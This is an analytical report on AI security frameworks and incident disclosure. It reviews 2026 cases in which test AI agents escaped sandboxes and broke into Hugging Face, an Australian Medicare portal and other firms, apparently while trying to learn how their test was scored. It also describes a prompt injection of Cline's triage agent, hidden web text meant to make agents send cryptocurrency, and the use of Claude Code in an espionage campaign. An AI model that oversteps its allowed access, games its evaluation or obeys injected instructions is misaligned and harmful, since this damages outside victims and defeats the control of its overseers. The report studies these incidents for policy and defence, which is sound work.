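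Neither column is a good measure of success. A member may receive information without sharing any, and a million indicators may be duplicates or out of date. The number of members also understates the service's reach, because some are industry bodies that can pass warnings on to their own members. The inspector general's office asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied, all private organisations. Those it interviewed found the service useful, though participants who had stopped paying attention to it were presumably less likely to reply.

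The 2015 Act was in force throughout these years, so a lack of legal protection can't explain the fall in membership, though protection may still be necessary. The inspector general's office blamed inadequate outreach by CISA, which has been working on a new recruitment strategy since September 2024. The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. Companies have less reason to contribute if they receive fewer alerts in return, and Daniel also told Roll Call that CISA had been issuing fewer, which he attributed to lower staffing and funding.

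The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility of requiring some organisations to share threat information, such as security firms and cloud providers that collect it from many customers. The 2024 figures suggest that a rule for a few of these firms could cover most of the volume. The platform that supplied 89% was already sharing, so a rule wouldn't have added anything from it, but it could have stopped such a large contributor from leaving. A rule also wouldn't bring in many accounts of how an attack on an AI agent worked, because the agent's owner usually has those details.

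### Why careful firms make frameworks look good

High uptake would be good news only if following a framework makes organisations safer. Comparing organisations that follow one with those that don't can give a very misleading answer, because careful organisations may be more likely to join.

Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate covers five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malware, and prompt software updates. The UK government has reported that organisations with these controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims, but this doesn't mean that getting certified would cut a firm's risk by 92%.

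Suppose careful firms make a claim once in 100 years and careless firms once in ten, and that every careful firm gets the certificate and no careless firm does. Certified firms would then make 90% fewer claims even if the certificate changed nothing. The controls almost certainly help, since they block common attacks, but the insurance figure doesn't show how much of the difference is due to them and how much to the kind of firm that adopts them.

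The bias can also make security measures look harmful. 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 42% of the smallest, according to a summary of the *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* for businesses in Northern Ireland. Large firms usually have more security staff and more formal controls, but they report more breaches because they attract more attacks and are better at noticing them.

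Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the controls instead of comparing firms. In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University took 200 known software flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet and worked out what would happen on small firms' networks with and without the Cyber Essentials controls. The controls fully or partly dealt with about 99% of the flaws. Differences in how careful firms are can't distort this result, but the study assumed that firms had applied the controls properly, and it wasn't about AI.

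Researchers can also follow the same organisations over time. DSIT's Cyber Security Longitudinal Survey does this for medium and large businesses and high-income charities, to see how their security measures relate to later incidents. Comparing an organisation with its own past rules out the effect of fixed traits, such as its industry, but not the effect of whatever made it change. For example, a company that suffers a serious breach may hire a security manager and get certified in the same year. Researchers might then attribute to certification an improvement that came from the manager's work.

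It would be better to study firms that got certified only because a government contract required it, since they didn't join out of caution. No such group exists yet for the AI frameworks, because few buyers have had time to write the European standard into their contracts.

The UK government could get much better evidence by choosing at random which shops get free help with the Code. If 1,000 shops applied and there was money for 500, random selection would make the shops that got help and those that didn't about equally careful at the start. Counting reported incidents afterwards would still mislead, because shops that had learned to read their logs would notice more attacks. Researchers should instead send every shop's agent the same set of harmless test emails, with the owners' consent, and count how many lead to a refund.

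## Whether organisations disclose incidents when no law compels them

Counts of reported incidents are also misleading if firms don't disclose what happens to them. The best recent evidence on whether they do comes from the 2026 incidents in which AI agents being tested entered outside systems. These cases show how quickly AI companies disclosed incidents involving their own systems, but they are weak evidence of how well organisations resist criminals, because the intruders were not human attackers.

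The companies were mostly free to choose whether to disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report such a breakout, and that no breakout so far has clearly met the definitions in state laws. The EU's AI Act may have covered the Hugging Face case, which EU officials are looking into.

A long gap between a break-in and its announcement can mean that the company was slow to notice the break-in, or that it noticed but waited to announce it. Better monitoring would fix the first problem. Only the second is a decision about disclosure, so it helps to know both when each company discovered the break-in and when it announced it.

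### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents in OpenAI's hacking test compromised parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI's technical report and the company's earlier posts give these dates for what followed:

| Date (2026) | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
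| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI adds details, including accounts its agents had entered on four other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes at a security conference how the agents had worked together |
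| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside researchers publish theirs |

OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly, telling Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later, but it had little chance of keeping its involvement secret. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI within days.

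Hugging Face's own conduct may be better evidence about ordinary attacks. When it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended, the company was in much the same position as a firm that a criminal has broken into. It didn't know who was responsible, and disclosure meant admitting that its defences had failed. Later that month it published a 23-page account, which Fortune (2026) covered. Defenders of voluntary frameworks say firms will act this way, but Hugging Face is one company, and its business depends on the trust of software developers who would notice a cover-up.

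OpenAI disclosed more under pressure. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report but given no date. The day before, its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident. The 37-page technical report came out 33 days later.

In its post of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and called its findings preliminary. The post didn't mention any earlier warnings, which OpenAI disclosed later. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published with the technical report, says that an internal team had seen an agent use a forbidden message board and reach the internet in late May. The technical report adds that an alert on 27 June led responders to the same kind of test, and that on-call staff advised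 there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, and two days later it resumed the tests.

OpenAI may not have understood what had happened by 21 July. It says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or its significance, and it concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But anyone who read only the first post would have thought OpenAI's monitoring had worked reasonably well. The ignored warnings were probably the most useful part of the account for other companies deciding how to monitor their own agents, and those companies had to wait five weeks to learn about them.

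Some victims remain anonymous. The technical report names Modal, a cloud company whose customer's application the agents took over, but refers to another company only as "Organization 1". That company may have asked for anonymity, since a firm can lose customers if it is named as a victim. OpenAI said in July that it was notifying the owners of affected services directly, but outsiders can't check whether it reached all of them.

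### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also invited in METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms in unusual detail. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI asked them back after they pointed out gaps in the data in their draft reports, and gave them more data each time.

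They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. Nobody could read all of that in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigators' review, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Nearly everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's network and the plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

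OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from the general terms of the arrangement. For commercial reasons, it limited the investigators to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and they paraphrased others. The investigators state on the first page that, except where the text says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. This makes the redactions much less worrying, because the investigators saw the missing material.

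The inquiry's scope limits it more than the redactions do. It provides good evidence about what the agents did, and it corrected the first public account, in which they were trying to get test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. But the inquiry has almost nothing on what OpenAI's staff knew, when they knew it, or why they didn't act on the warnings in May and June, so the public has only OpenAI's account of this.

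The investigators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in next time. They say this concern affected some judgement calls during drafting, but they stand by their findings. Anyone who investigates by invitation will face the same pressure, and a company that doesn't want to be investigated can choose not to invite anyone.

### The Medicare portal

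In the Australian case, the victim had not noticed the breach. At around 4 or 5am on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government data portal, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

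| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to confirmation that the flaw was real | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| From confirmation to word reaching the Prime Minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 |

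Services Australia heard about the break-in 83 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, so OpenAI may have known somewhat earlier. If a rule had required OpenAI to tell the victim on the day it documented the break-in, Services Australia would still have waited 54 days.

The other 29 days are harder to defend, because OpenAI knew that anyone could make a government server carry out instructions without an account or password, and the server's owner did not know this. No human attacker caused this incident, but OpenAI's silence left the portal open to any criminal who found the same flaw during those weeks. Services Australia still did not know on 26 August, when OpenAI published its long report on the Hugging Face case.

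OpenAI has since apologised. According to Fischer and Presta, it accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. In July, it had published preliminary findings on Hugging Face within a day or so.

The email arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday, in an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. It reported a "security vulnerability", offered a briefing, and said that OpenAI had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Staff found it during a daily sweep of the inbox on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and started validating it on Monday. The agency's security centre is staffed around the clock, so a phone call there might have avoided most of the weekend's delay.

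The email's wording probably also delayed the response. It referred to a "vulnerability", so staff first checked whether one existed. If it had reported a break-in that had already happened, they might have gone straight to looking for damage and warning their superiors. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all learned of the incident nine days after the email.

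The case was public by 23 September. The messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready, so by then officials had their own reasons to control the timing. The detailed timeline came out only on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents. Nobody can make such a request for most incidents at private companies.

### Google, Anthropic and Meta

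Google's model Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. That period includes both the time it took to discover the break-ins and the time Google spent deciding what to say, and it doesn't show how long the three companies waited to be told. A company can tell its victims promptly and the public late, which is much better for the victims than the reverse.

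Anthropic published its own report on its incidents, which followed a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator over internet access. Fischer and Presta see this report and OpenAI's as a sign that frontier developers are governing themselves more. A mistake in setting up a sandbox let Meta's AI breach an outside firm during security testing, and NPR, the American public broadcaster, was reporting the breach by 8 August. Both cases became public in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, when journalists and politicians were asking every large developer whether the same thing had happened to it, so it is hard to know what either company would have done without that pressure.

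Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. An agent that escapes doesn't necessarily break into anything. The coverage also includes some larger numbers that don't count incidents. The 17,600 automated actions that Hugging Face found in its logs and the 70,000 messages and files that METR's team analysed all belong to one incident.

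### The October 2026 key practices

The US government responded to the summer's events with another voluntary document. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It is aimed at organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, and it has ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

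The document calls the 2026 incidents "control incidents". In a control incident, one or more agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told them to take, and these actions compromise limits the operator set to define the task or to keep humans in charge. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

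The Hugging Face and Medicare cases clearly qualify. OpenAI's May discovery probably does too, since an agent had reached the internet against the rules, even though OpenAI hadn't linked it to harm to anyone. If not, it was at least a near miss.

The email about the broken lamp would not qualify as a control incident because, under a footnote, actions resulting from prompt injection count as instructed by the attacker. A £900 refund to a stranger would be a control incident if the online shop's agent made it on its own initiative, but an ordinary security incident if the agent was following instructions in the stranger's email. In the second case, the shop would have to look to CISA's playbook for advice on reporting it. The distinction makes sense for engineers, who need different fixes for the two problems, but it leaves most attacks by people out of the government's newest advice on disclosure.

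The same event can also be a different kind of incident for each party. On 16 July Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident, because its systems were the target. OpenAI's agents were the source, so OpenAI had a control incident, which it didn't yet know about.

The last three practices in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) form its "report" stage, which consists of coordinating with affected parties, notifying government, and sharing information publicly. Separating them is useful because each audience has different needs. A victim needs technical details quickly so that it can fix the flaw. A government needs enough reports to see a pattern across companies. The public can usually wait longer, and should if the flaw has not been fixed.

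Once OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face incident, it did well on all three practices. It told the victim and the public within two days of its own alert, and it reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, although officials there judged the report insufficient. In the Medicare case, OpenAI did badly on the first practice, and on the second as well, because the victim was a government agency and heard through a tip-off inbox. Google told the public when a newspaper already had the story, which hardly counts as sharing. None of the companies had this document at the time, but no company needs federal guidance to know that it should tell people when it has broken into their computers.

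The document might not have changed what happened to Medicare. The agencies say some of the practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity, and they ask each organisation to set its own criteria for this. They list severity scores among the areas for future work. OpenAI had found no sign of access to personal records, deleted data or lasting access, so it could have scored the incident as minor, even though Australia's government set up a taskforce over it. A company that judges the severity of an incident it caused will tend to see less urgency than the victim does.

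One preparatory practice is for developers to create a channel through which outsiders who find an agent in their systems can report it to the developers. Hugging Face could have used such a channel on 14 July to send developers its evidence and ask whose agent it was. Under Practice 2.4, developers would partner with independent outside auditors, who could eventually answer some of the questions that METR's team had no mandate to ask, depending on what their contracts let them examine.

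The agencies still have to work out how incident reports will be passed on. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*, a set of slides on NIST's website, distinguishes formal reports, which go one way to an authority within a set period, from information sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions. The October document invites both, but neither is a legal duty. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November about a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists incident information sharing among the areas for future work. A year earlier, CNAS (2025) had warned that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a few companies and that the government was trying to catch up. After the summer of 2026, officials still depended on those companies to report incidents to them.

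### Attacks that companies keep quiet about

Five cases at four AI companies are too few to show how firms in general behave. Research on ordinary cyberattacks, in which the intruders were people, covers far more cases.

In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that publicly traded companies disclosed themselves with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later uncovered. In the month an attack came to light, the company's share value fell by about 0.7% if the company had disclosed it and about 3.6% if it had not. Amir and colleagues conclude that managers tend to disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones.

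They also estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is roughly a 40% chance that one has happened. Suppose, for example, that news of an attack would take 5% off the share price. If investors suspect nothing, an announcement lowers the price by the full 5%. If they think an attack is 40% likely, the price has already dropped by 2%, and the announcement lowers it by only another 3%. The chance that someone else will reveal the attack has also gone up. So managers have most reason to stay silent when nobody suspects anything, which is also when a warning would be most useful to everyone else.

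The 3.6% fall in share price probably overstates how serious the withheld attacks were, because investors may be punishing companies for hiding an attack as well as for the attack itself. Outsiders are also more likely to find big attacks, and Amir and colleagues could study only the withheld attacks that surfaced. If companies withheld 100 attacks, 10 of them severe, and outsiders uncovered eight of the severe ones and nine of the rest, nearly half of the attacks that surfaced would be severe, compared with a tenth of all those withheld. The result is therefore good evidence that companies hide some serious attacks, but weaker evidence that they hide serious attacks more often than minor ones.

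The AI cases fit the idea about suspicion quite well. OpenAI disclosed quickly when Hugging Face already knew about the break-in and was close to identifying the culprit. It was slow to disclose when nobody in Canberra suspected anything, and Google told the public once a newspaper had the story. The idea about severity fits less well, because OpenAI disclosed its worst incident fastest. With so few cases, this could easily be chance, and OpenAI isn't a listed company with a daily share price to worry about.

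Surveys of staff also suggest that some organisations conceal breaches. In a 2023 survey by the security company Bitdefender, 42% of IT and security professionals said they had been told to keep a breach confidential when they knew it should be reported, and 30% said they had kept one confidential. Bitdefender sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results. The survey also counted people rather than breaches, so several respondents may have been describing the same incident. Still, so many people are unlikely to have invented an instruction that reflects badly on their employers.

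*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) provides the best evidence that fear of lawsuits is one reason organisations don't disclose incidents. It draws on interviews with more than 60 people who handle breaches, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators. In the United States, a court may treat an investigator's findings as confidential if the investigator was working for the victim's lawyers. To protect that confidentiality, lawyers may tell investigators not to put recommendations in writing and may limit who inside the company can see the conclusions. If the company's own security staff never receive the lessons of an attack, the company can't share them with others.

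This supports the argument that punishment makes firms less candid, which had little direct evidence from AI security. OpenAI also had outside lawyers, and its technical report says the forensic experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were there to assist the lawyers, but OpenAI still published a long report. Lawyers evidently don't always prevent disclosure, though very few companies face as many people demanding answers as OpenAI did that July.

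### Why incident databases can't give a disclosure rate

Public databases seem like the place to find out what share of AI security incidents companies disclose. A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly from news articles. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that searches the news automatically. Both are useful for finding examples of a particular kind of failure.

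Neither can give a disclosure rate, which is

disclosure rate = incidents that companies disclosed ÷ all incidents that happened

A database built from public reports can't be used to calculate what share of all incidents organisations disclose, because it leaves out the incidents that nobody made public. The share of its entries that companies disclosed themselves is a different number, and can be a badly wrong estimate of the overall disclosure rate.

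Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year. Companies disclose 30 of them, and journalists uncover 10 of the other 70. A database that records both has 40 entries for that year. Companies disclosed 75% of those entries, but only 30% of all incidents. The next year, companies again disclose 30 of 100 incidents, but journalists work harder and uncover 35 of the rest. The database has 65 entries for the second year, and the companies' share falls to 46%. Anyone who relied on the database would conclude that companies had become more secretive, even though they still disclosed 30% of incidents.

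Records of past incidents can be incomplete for years. Hackers stole data on 57 million of Uber's users and drivers in 2016, and Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty. It didn't tell the public until November 2017, under a new chief executive. A count of 2016 breaches made at the end of that year would have missed one of the biggest.

The entries are also hard to add up. An editor could record the Hugging Face case as one incident, or list the accounts on four other services separately. The AI databases cover much more than security, so a total for "AI incidents" will include fake videos of politicians and biased hiring software. More entries in 2026 than in 2025 could mean more attacks, more AI in use, or more reporters assigned to the subject.

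Statisticians can estimate how many incidents are missing from lists like these with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose companies disclose 30 incidents, journalists independently find 20, and six are on both lists. The journalists then found a fifth of the incidents that companies disclosed. If they also found a fifth of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but these aren't, because journalists look hardest where a company has already admitted something, and companies also disclose incidents because journalists are asking, as Google did. Both increase the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimate too low.

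Calculating a true disclosure rate requires knowing about every incident, including those nobody reported. This has been possible at least once with human attackers. In July 2022 the FBI secretly got into the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and stayed there for about seven months. It could identify victims whether or not they came forward. The FBI's director said in January 2023 that only about 20% of them had reported to law enforcement. This figure covers one gang's victims and counts reports to the authorities rather than public disclosures. Firms that won't tell the police in confidence seem unlikely to tell the public, though some must have had no choice once their systems went down.

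AI developers could produce a similar figure for their own agents, because they hold the logs. OpenAI has already found the Medicare intrusion by searching billions of runs. Without naming the owners, it could publish how many outside systems its agents entered without permission, how many of the owners it has told, and how long each waited to be told. An outside auditor with access to the same logs would have to check these figures, since the company would be reporting its own failures to disclose.

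## Whether following the frameworks would have stopped real attacks

Five attacks, all carried out by people, are public in enough detail to compare what went wrong with what the Cyber AI Profile and the UK Code recommend.

The Profile has 106 outcomes, and someone who already knows how an attack worked can nearly always find one that fits. This makes it easy to overestimate how much the Profile would have helped. It is harder to tell whether an organisation that had worked through the list beforehand would have made the specific change needed to stop the attack. Two of the attacks happened before Megas and colleagues published the draft Profile on 16 December 2025, so the victims couldn't have followed it, although the UK Code and NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework were already available.

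### Attacks through software packages

Most software includes packages that other people publish in public registries, and developers' computers often fetch the newest version automatically. An attacker who can publish under a trusted name reaches everyone who installs the update.

Nx is a free tool for building and testing software, with about 6 million installs a week. Many people who build AI products use tools like it, though it isn't an AI product itself. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is the Nx team's account of how attackers published malicious versions of the tool on 26 August 2025. The attackers got in through an automated check that ran whenever an outsider proposed a change to the code. The check had permission to alter the project, and they used this to steal the credential for publishing Nx releases.

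The malicious versions stayed online for four hours. They searched developers' computers for passwords and keys, tried to use any AI tools installed there, such as Claude and Gemini, and posted what they found publicly on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Somebody then used stolen credentials to make private projects public. In this second wave, the security company Wiz counted more than 190 users and organisations and over 3,000 projects affected, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Nx Packages in s1ngularity* (2025). Wiz couldn't tell whether the same attacker was responsible, because the first attack had left the credentials where anyone could read them.

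Nx had frequent security audits for SOC 2, a common American certification, and required at least one designated owner to approve every change to the code. But its automated checks still had write access to the project. GitHub had made read-only access the default for new projects in February 2023 but left older projects, including Nx, on the previous setting. The Profile's outcome on least privilege, a priority 1, covers this situation, and a read-only setting would probably have stopped the attackers before they reached the publishing credential. It is less clear that another general list would have led Nx to change the setting, since the audits had not.

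LiteLLM is closer to the core of AI development. It gives programs a single way to call many companies' models, so it often runs on machines that hold valuable keys. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two versions of it that stole cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. They got in through Trivy, a free security scanner they had already compromised. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three weaknesses in their release process: every step ran in one shared environment, that environment held long-lived publishing credentials, and the process downloaded the scanner without specifying a version.

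Frameworks encourage steps such as security scans, but in this case the attackers could exploit the scan because the scanner had access to credentials it did not need.

The scale of the attack is uncertain. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes before the registry blocked the package, while *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), by the security vendor Snyk, puts it at about three hours. Snyk also reports roughly 3.4 million downloads a day, which implies about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours. The number of infected computers must be lower, since some downloads fetched older versions and automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

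Attackers may have stolen keys from LiteLLM users who installed the newest version during the attack. Users who had "pinned" an older version were safe, because their systems would install only that exact release.

The third package, Cline, is an AI coding assistant, and its case is the best documented example of prompt injection leading to a real intrusion. In December 2025 its developers set up an AI agent to sort problem reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent had only read access to the code, but it shared temporary storage with the process that published releases and held the credentials for doing so.

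A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Nobody dealt with his report until he went public on 9 February, 39 days later. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February somebody used the credential that still worked to publish an altered version, which stayed up for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times (LWN, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, 2026). The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, without asking the user. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken users' data, so the damage was small, though an attacker with the same access could have installed something much worse.

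The AI Incident Database (2026) describes an unknown actor who "reportedly" used prompt injection to get the credential. Cline confirms that the flaw existed and that somebody misused the credential, but not that this intruder used the flaw to get it. Prompt injection is therefore very probably the cause, but this is unconfirmed.

Cline launched the agent five days after NIST released the draft Profile, which advises organisations to limit, isolate or forbid agents' ability to run arbitrary code. Following that advice would have prevented the attack. Answering Khan's report promptly would probably have prevented it too, and Cline had more than six weeks to do so. The Profile gives the handling of vulnerability reports a priority of 3 under Secure, so an organisation that started with the priority 1 items would have reached it late.

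All three malicious releases were taken down within eight hours. Any organisation that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided them, and LiteLLM now plans such a waiting period for the packages it depends on. But if everyone waited, finding malicious releases would depend on people whose job is to inspect new ones. Users help find them now. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company, an outside user of LiteLLM, was the first to report the compromise to the registry.

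### Attacks carried out with AI

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which control what traffic may enter a network, in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) attributes this to one person or a very small group with low to medium technical skill, who used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. The firewalls' owners had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second proof of identity, and the attacker got in without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

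The attacker moved from the firewalls into several organisations' networks, copied complete sets of login credentials and targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before a ransomware attack. Either requiring a second proof of identity or closing the management pages to outsiders would have stopped most of this at the first step.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also learned where the attacker failed, because the attacker had left plans and notes on a server that anyone could read. The notes record repeated failures against targets whose owners had installed updates or closed the ports the attacker needed. In one organisation that the attacker had already broken into, the notes describe the most important systems as "well-protected". AWS found that the attacker usually responded to good defences by moving on to an easier target.

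These notes are better evidence than most accounts of breaches because they include failed attacks and show the same attacker using the same tools on both well-defended and badly defended systems. The attacker did much worse against the well-defended ones. Well-defended organisations probably differ in other ways too, so their defences may not explain all of the difference.

The espionage campaign of September 2025 involved a more capable attacker. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

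Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness in a target's systems, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, it used stolen credentials to copy a database and create an account for later access. The tools were mostly free ones that security testers already use. Claude also made up some results, such as credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output.

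Anthropic doesn't name the victims or describe their defences, so any judgement about which controls would have helped is partly a guess. Limits on each account's access would have restricted what the group could reach with stolen credentials. The agents sent several requests a second at their peak, so a victim that monitored its logs had some chance of noticing them. Neither measure would necessarily have kept the group out, particularly if it used unpatched flaws.

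### How the attacks match the controls

The effects in this table assume that the organisation had applied the control properly in the place where the attacker struck.

| Attack | Way in | Control that fits best | Did the victim have it? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Automated check with too much access | Least privilege (Profile PR.AA-05) | No, despite regular audits | Prevented |
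| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Software weaknesses, then stolen credentials | Least privilege and logging (Profile PR.AA-05 and PR.PS-04) | Unknown | Probably limited |
| FortiGate firewalls, January to February 2026 | Weak passwords on exposed management pages | Stronger authentication (Profile PR.AA-03) | No | Mostly prevented |
| Cline, February 2026 | Probably prompt injection of an agent that could run commands | Limits on the agent (Profile PR.AA-05, Code 2.6) | Partly | Prevented |
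| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Compromised security scanner | Supply-chain checks and least privilege (Code principle 7, Profile PR.AA-05) | No | Prevented at LiteLLM; pinning protected users |

Least privilege appears in four of the five rows. It is among the oldest advice in computer security, but it is hard to apply everywhere. Suppose a software company has 200 automated processes and sets each one's permissions correctly 98% of the time. On average, four will be wrong, and the chance that all 200 are right is under 2%. The company could honestly say that it follows the Profile's advice on permissions, but an attacker who checked all 200 processes would probably still find a way in.

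This can happen even with a single agent, as it did at Cline. Anyone checking the agent's GitHub permissions would have seen read-only access to the code and might well have concluded that it met provision 2.6 of the UK Code. The problem was in the storage that the agent shared with another process.

The Code would also have been of little use to the owners of the firewalls, because it covers the security of AI systems. The attacker used AI, but the owners could have been attacked without having any AI systems of their own. Cyber Essentials or the Profile's Thwart focus area would have helped them more.

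The attack on Cline probably used a method that only works on AI, but Cline's developers had also made an ordinary mistake with permissions. They let its agent run commands, which it didn't need to do to sort problem reports. So even this case doesn't show an agent doing serious damage with access it can't do without, which is what the frameworks' critics need to show.

Such a case may not be far off. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack. The hidden text proves only that someone tried the attack, but an agent that buys things for its owner must be able to make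 payments, which is the ability the hidden text was meant to exploit.

### Exploitation times and revision times

After a software flaw is published, defenders try to patch it before attackers use it. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in a year, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. Organisations meanwhile took longer to patch flaws. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found a median patching time of 32 days the year before, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026). Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median has since grown by 11 days, which makes it 43.

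NIST is much slower than either. It was still reviewing comments on the draft Profile nine and a half months after the comment deadline, a period almost 60 times as long as Rapid7's median interval.

Attackers are faster than the five-day figure suggests, because CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue after somebody notices an attack. But the catalogue includes only flaws that attackers have used. Rapid7 counted 146 serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before, but these were about 0.8% of the number published. An organisation that can identify those few and patch them first doesn't have to fix everything within five days.

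Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimates an average time to exploitation of minus seven days, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026). A negative number means that attackers used the flaw before a patch existed. The average can be negative even if attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. For example, if they exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average would be minus seven days, but prompt patching could have helped with nine of the ten. The estimate is therefore compatible with Rapid7's median, which also comes from a different set of flaws.

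Comparing these times with NIST's drafting schedule makes the frameworks look worse than they are. The Profile doesn't list individual flaws, and its advice to keep software updated still applies when somebody finds a new one. Slow revision does more harm when a new kind of attack calls for advice that nobody has written yet, which wasn't the problem in any of these five cases. Even for Cline, whose agent posed a fairly new kind of risk, the relevant advice was already public in draft when the developers switched the agent on.

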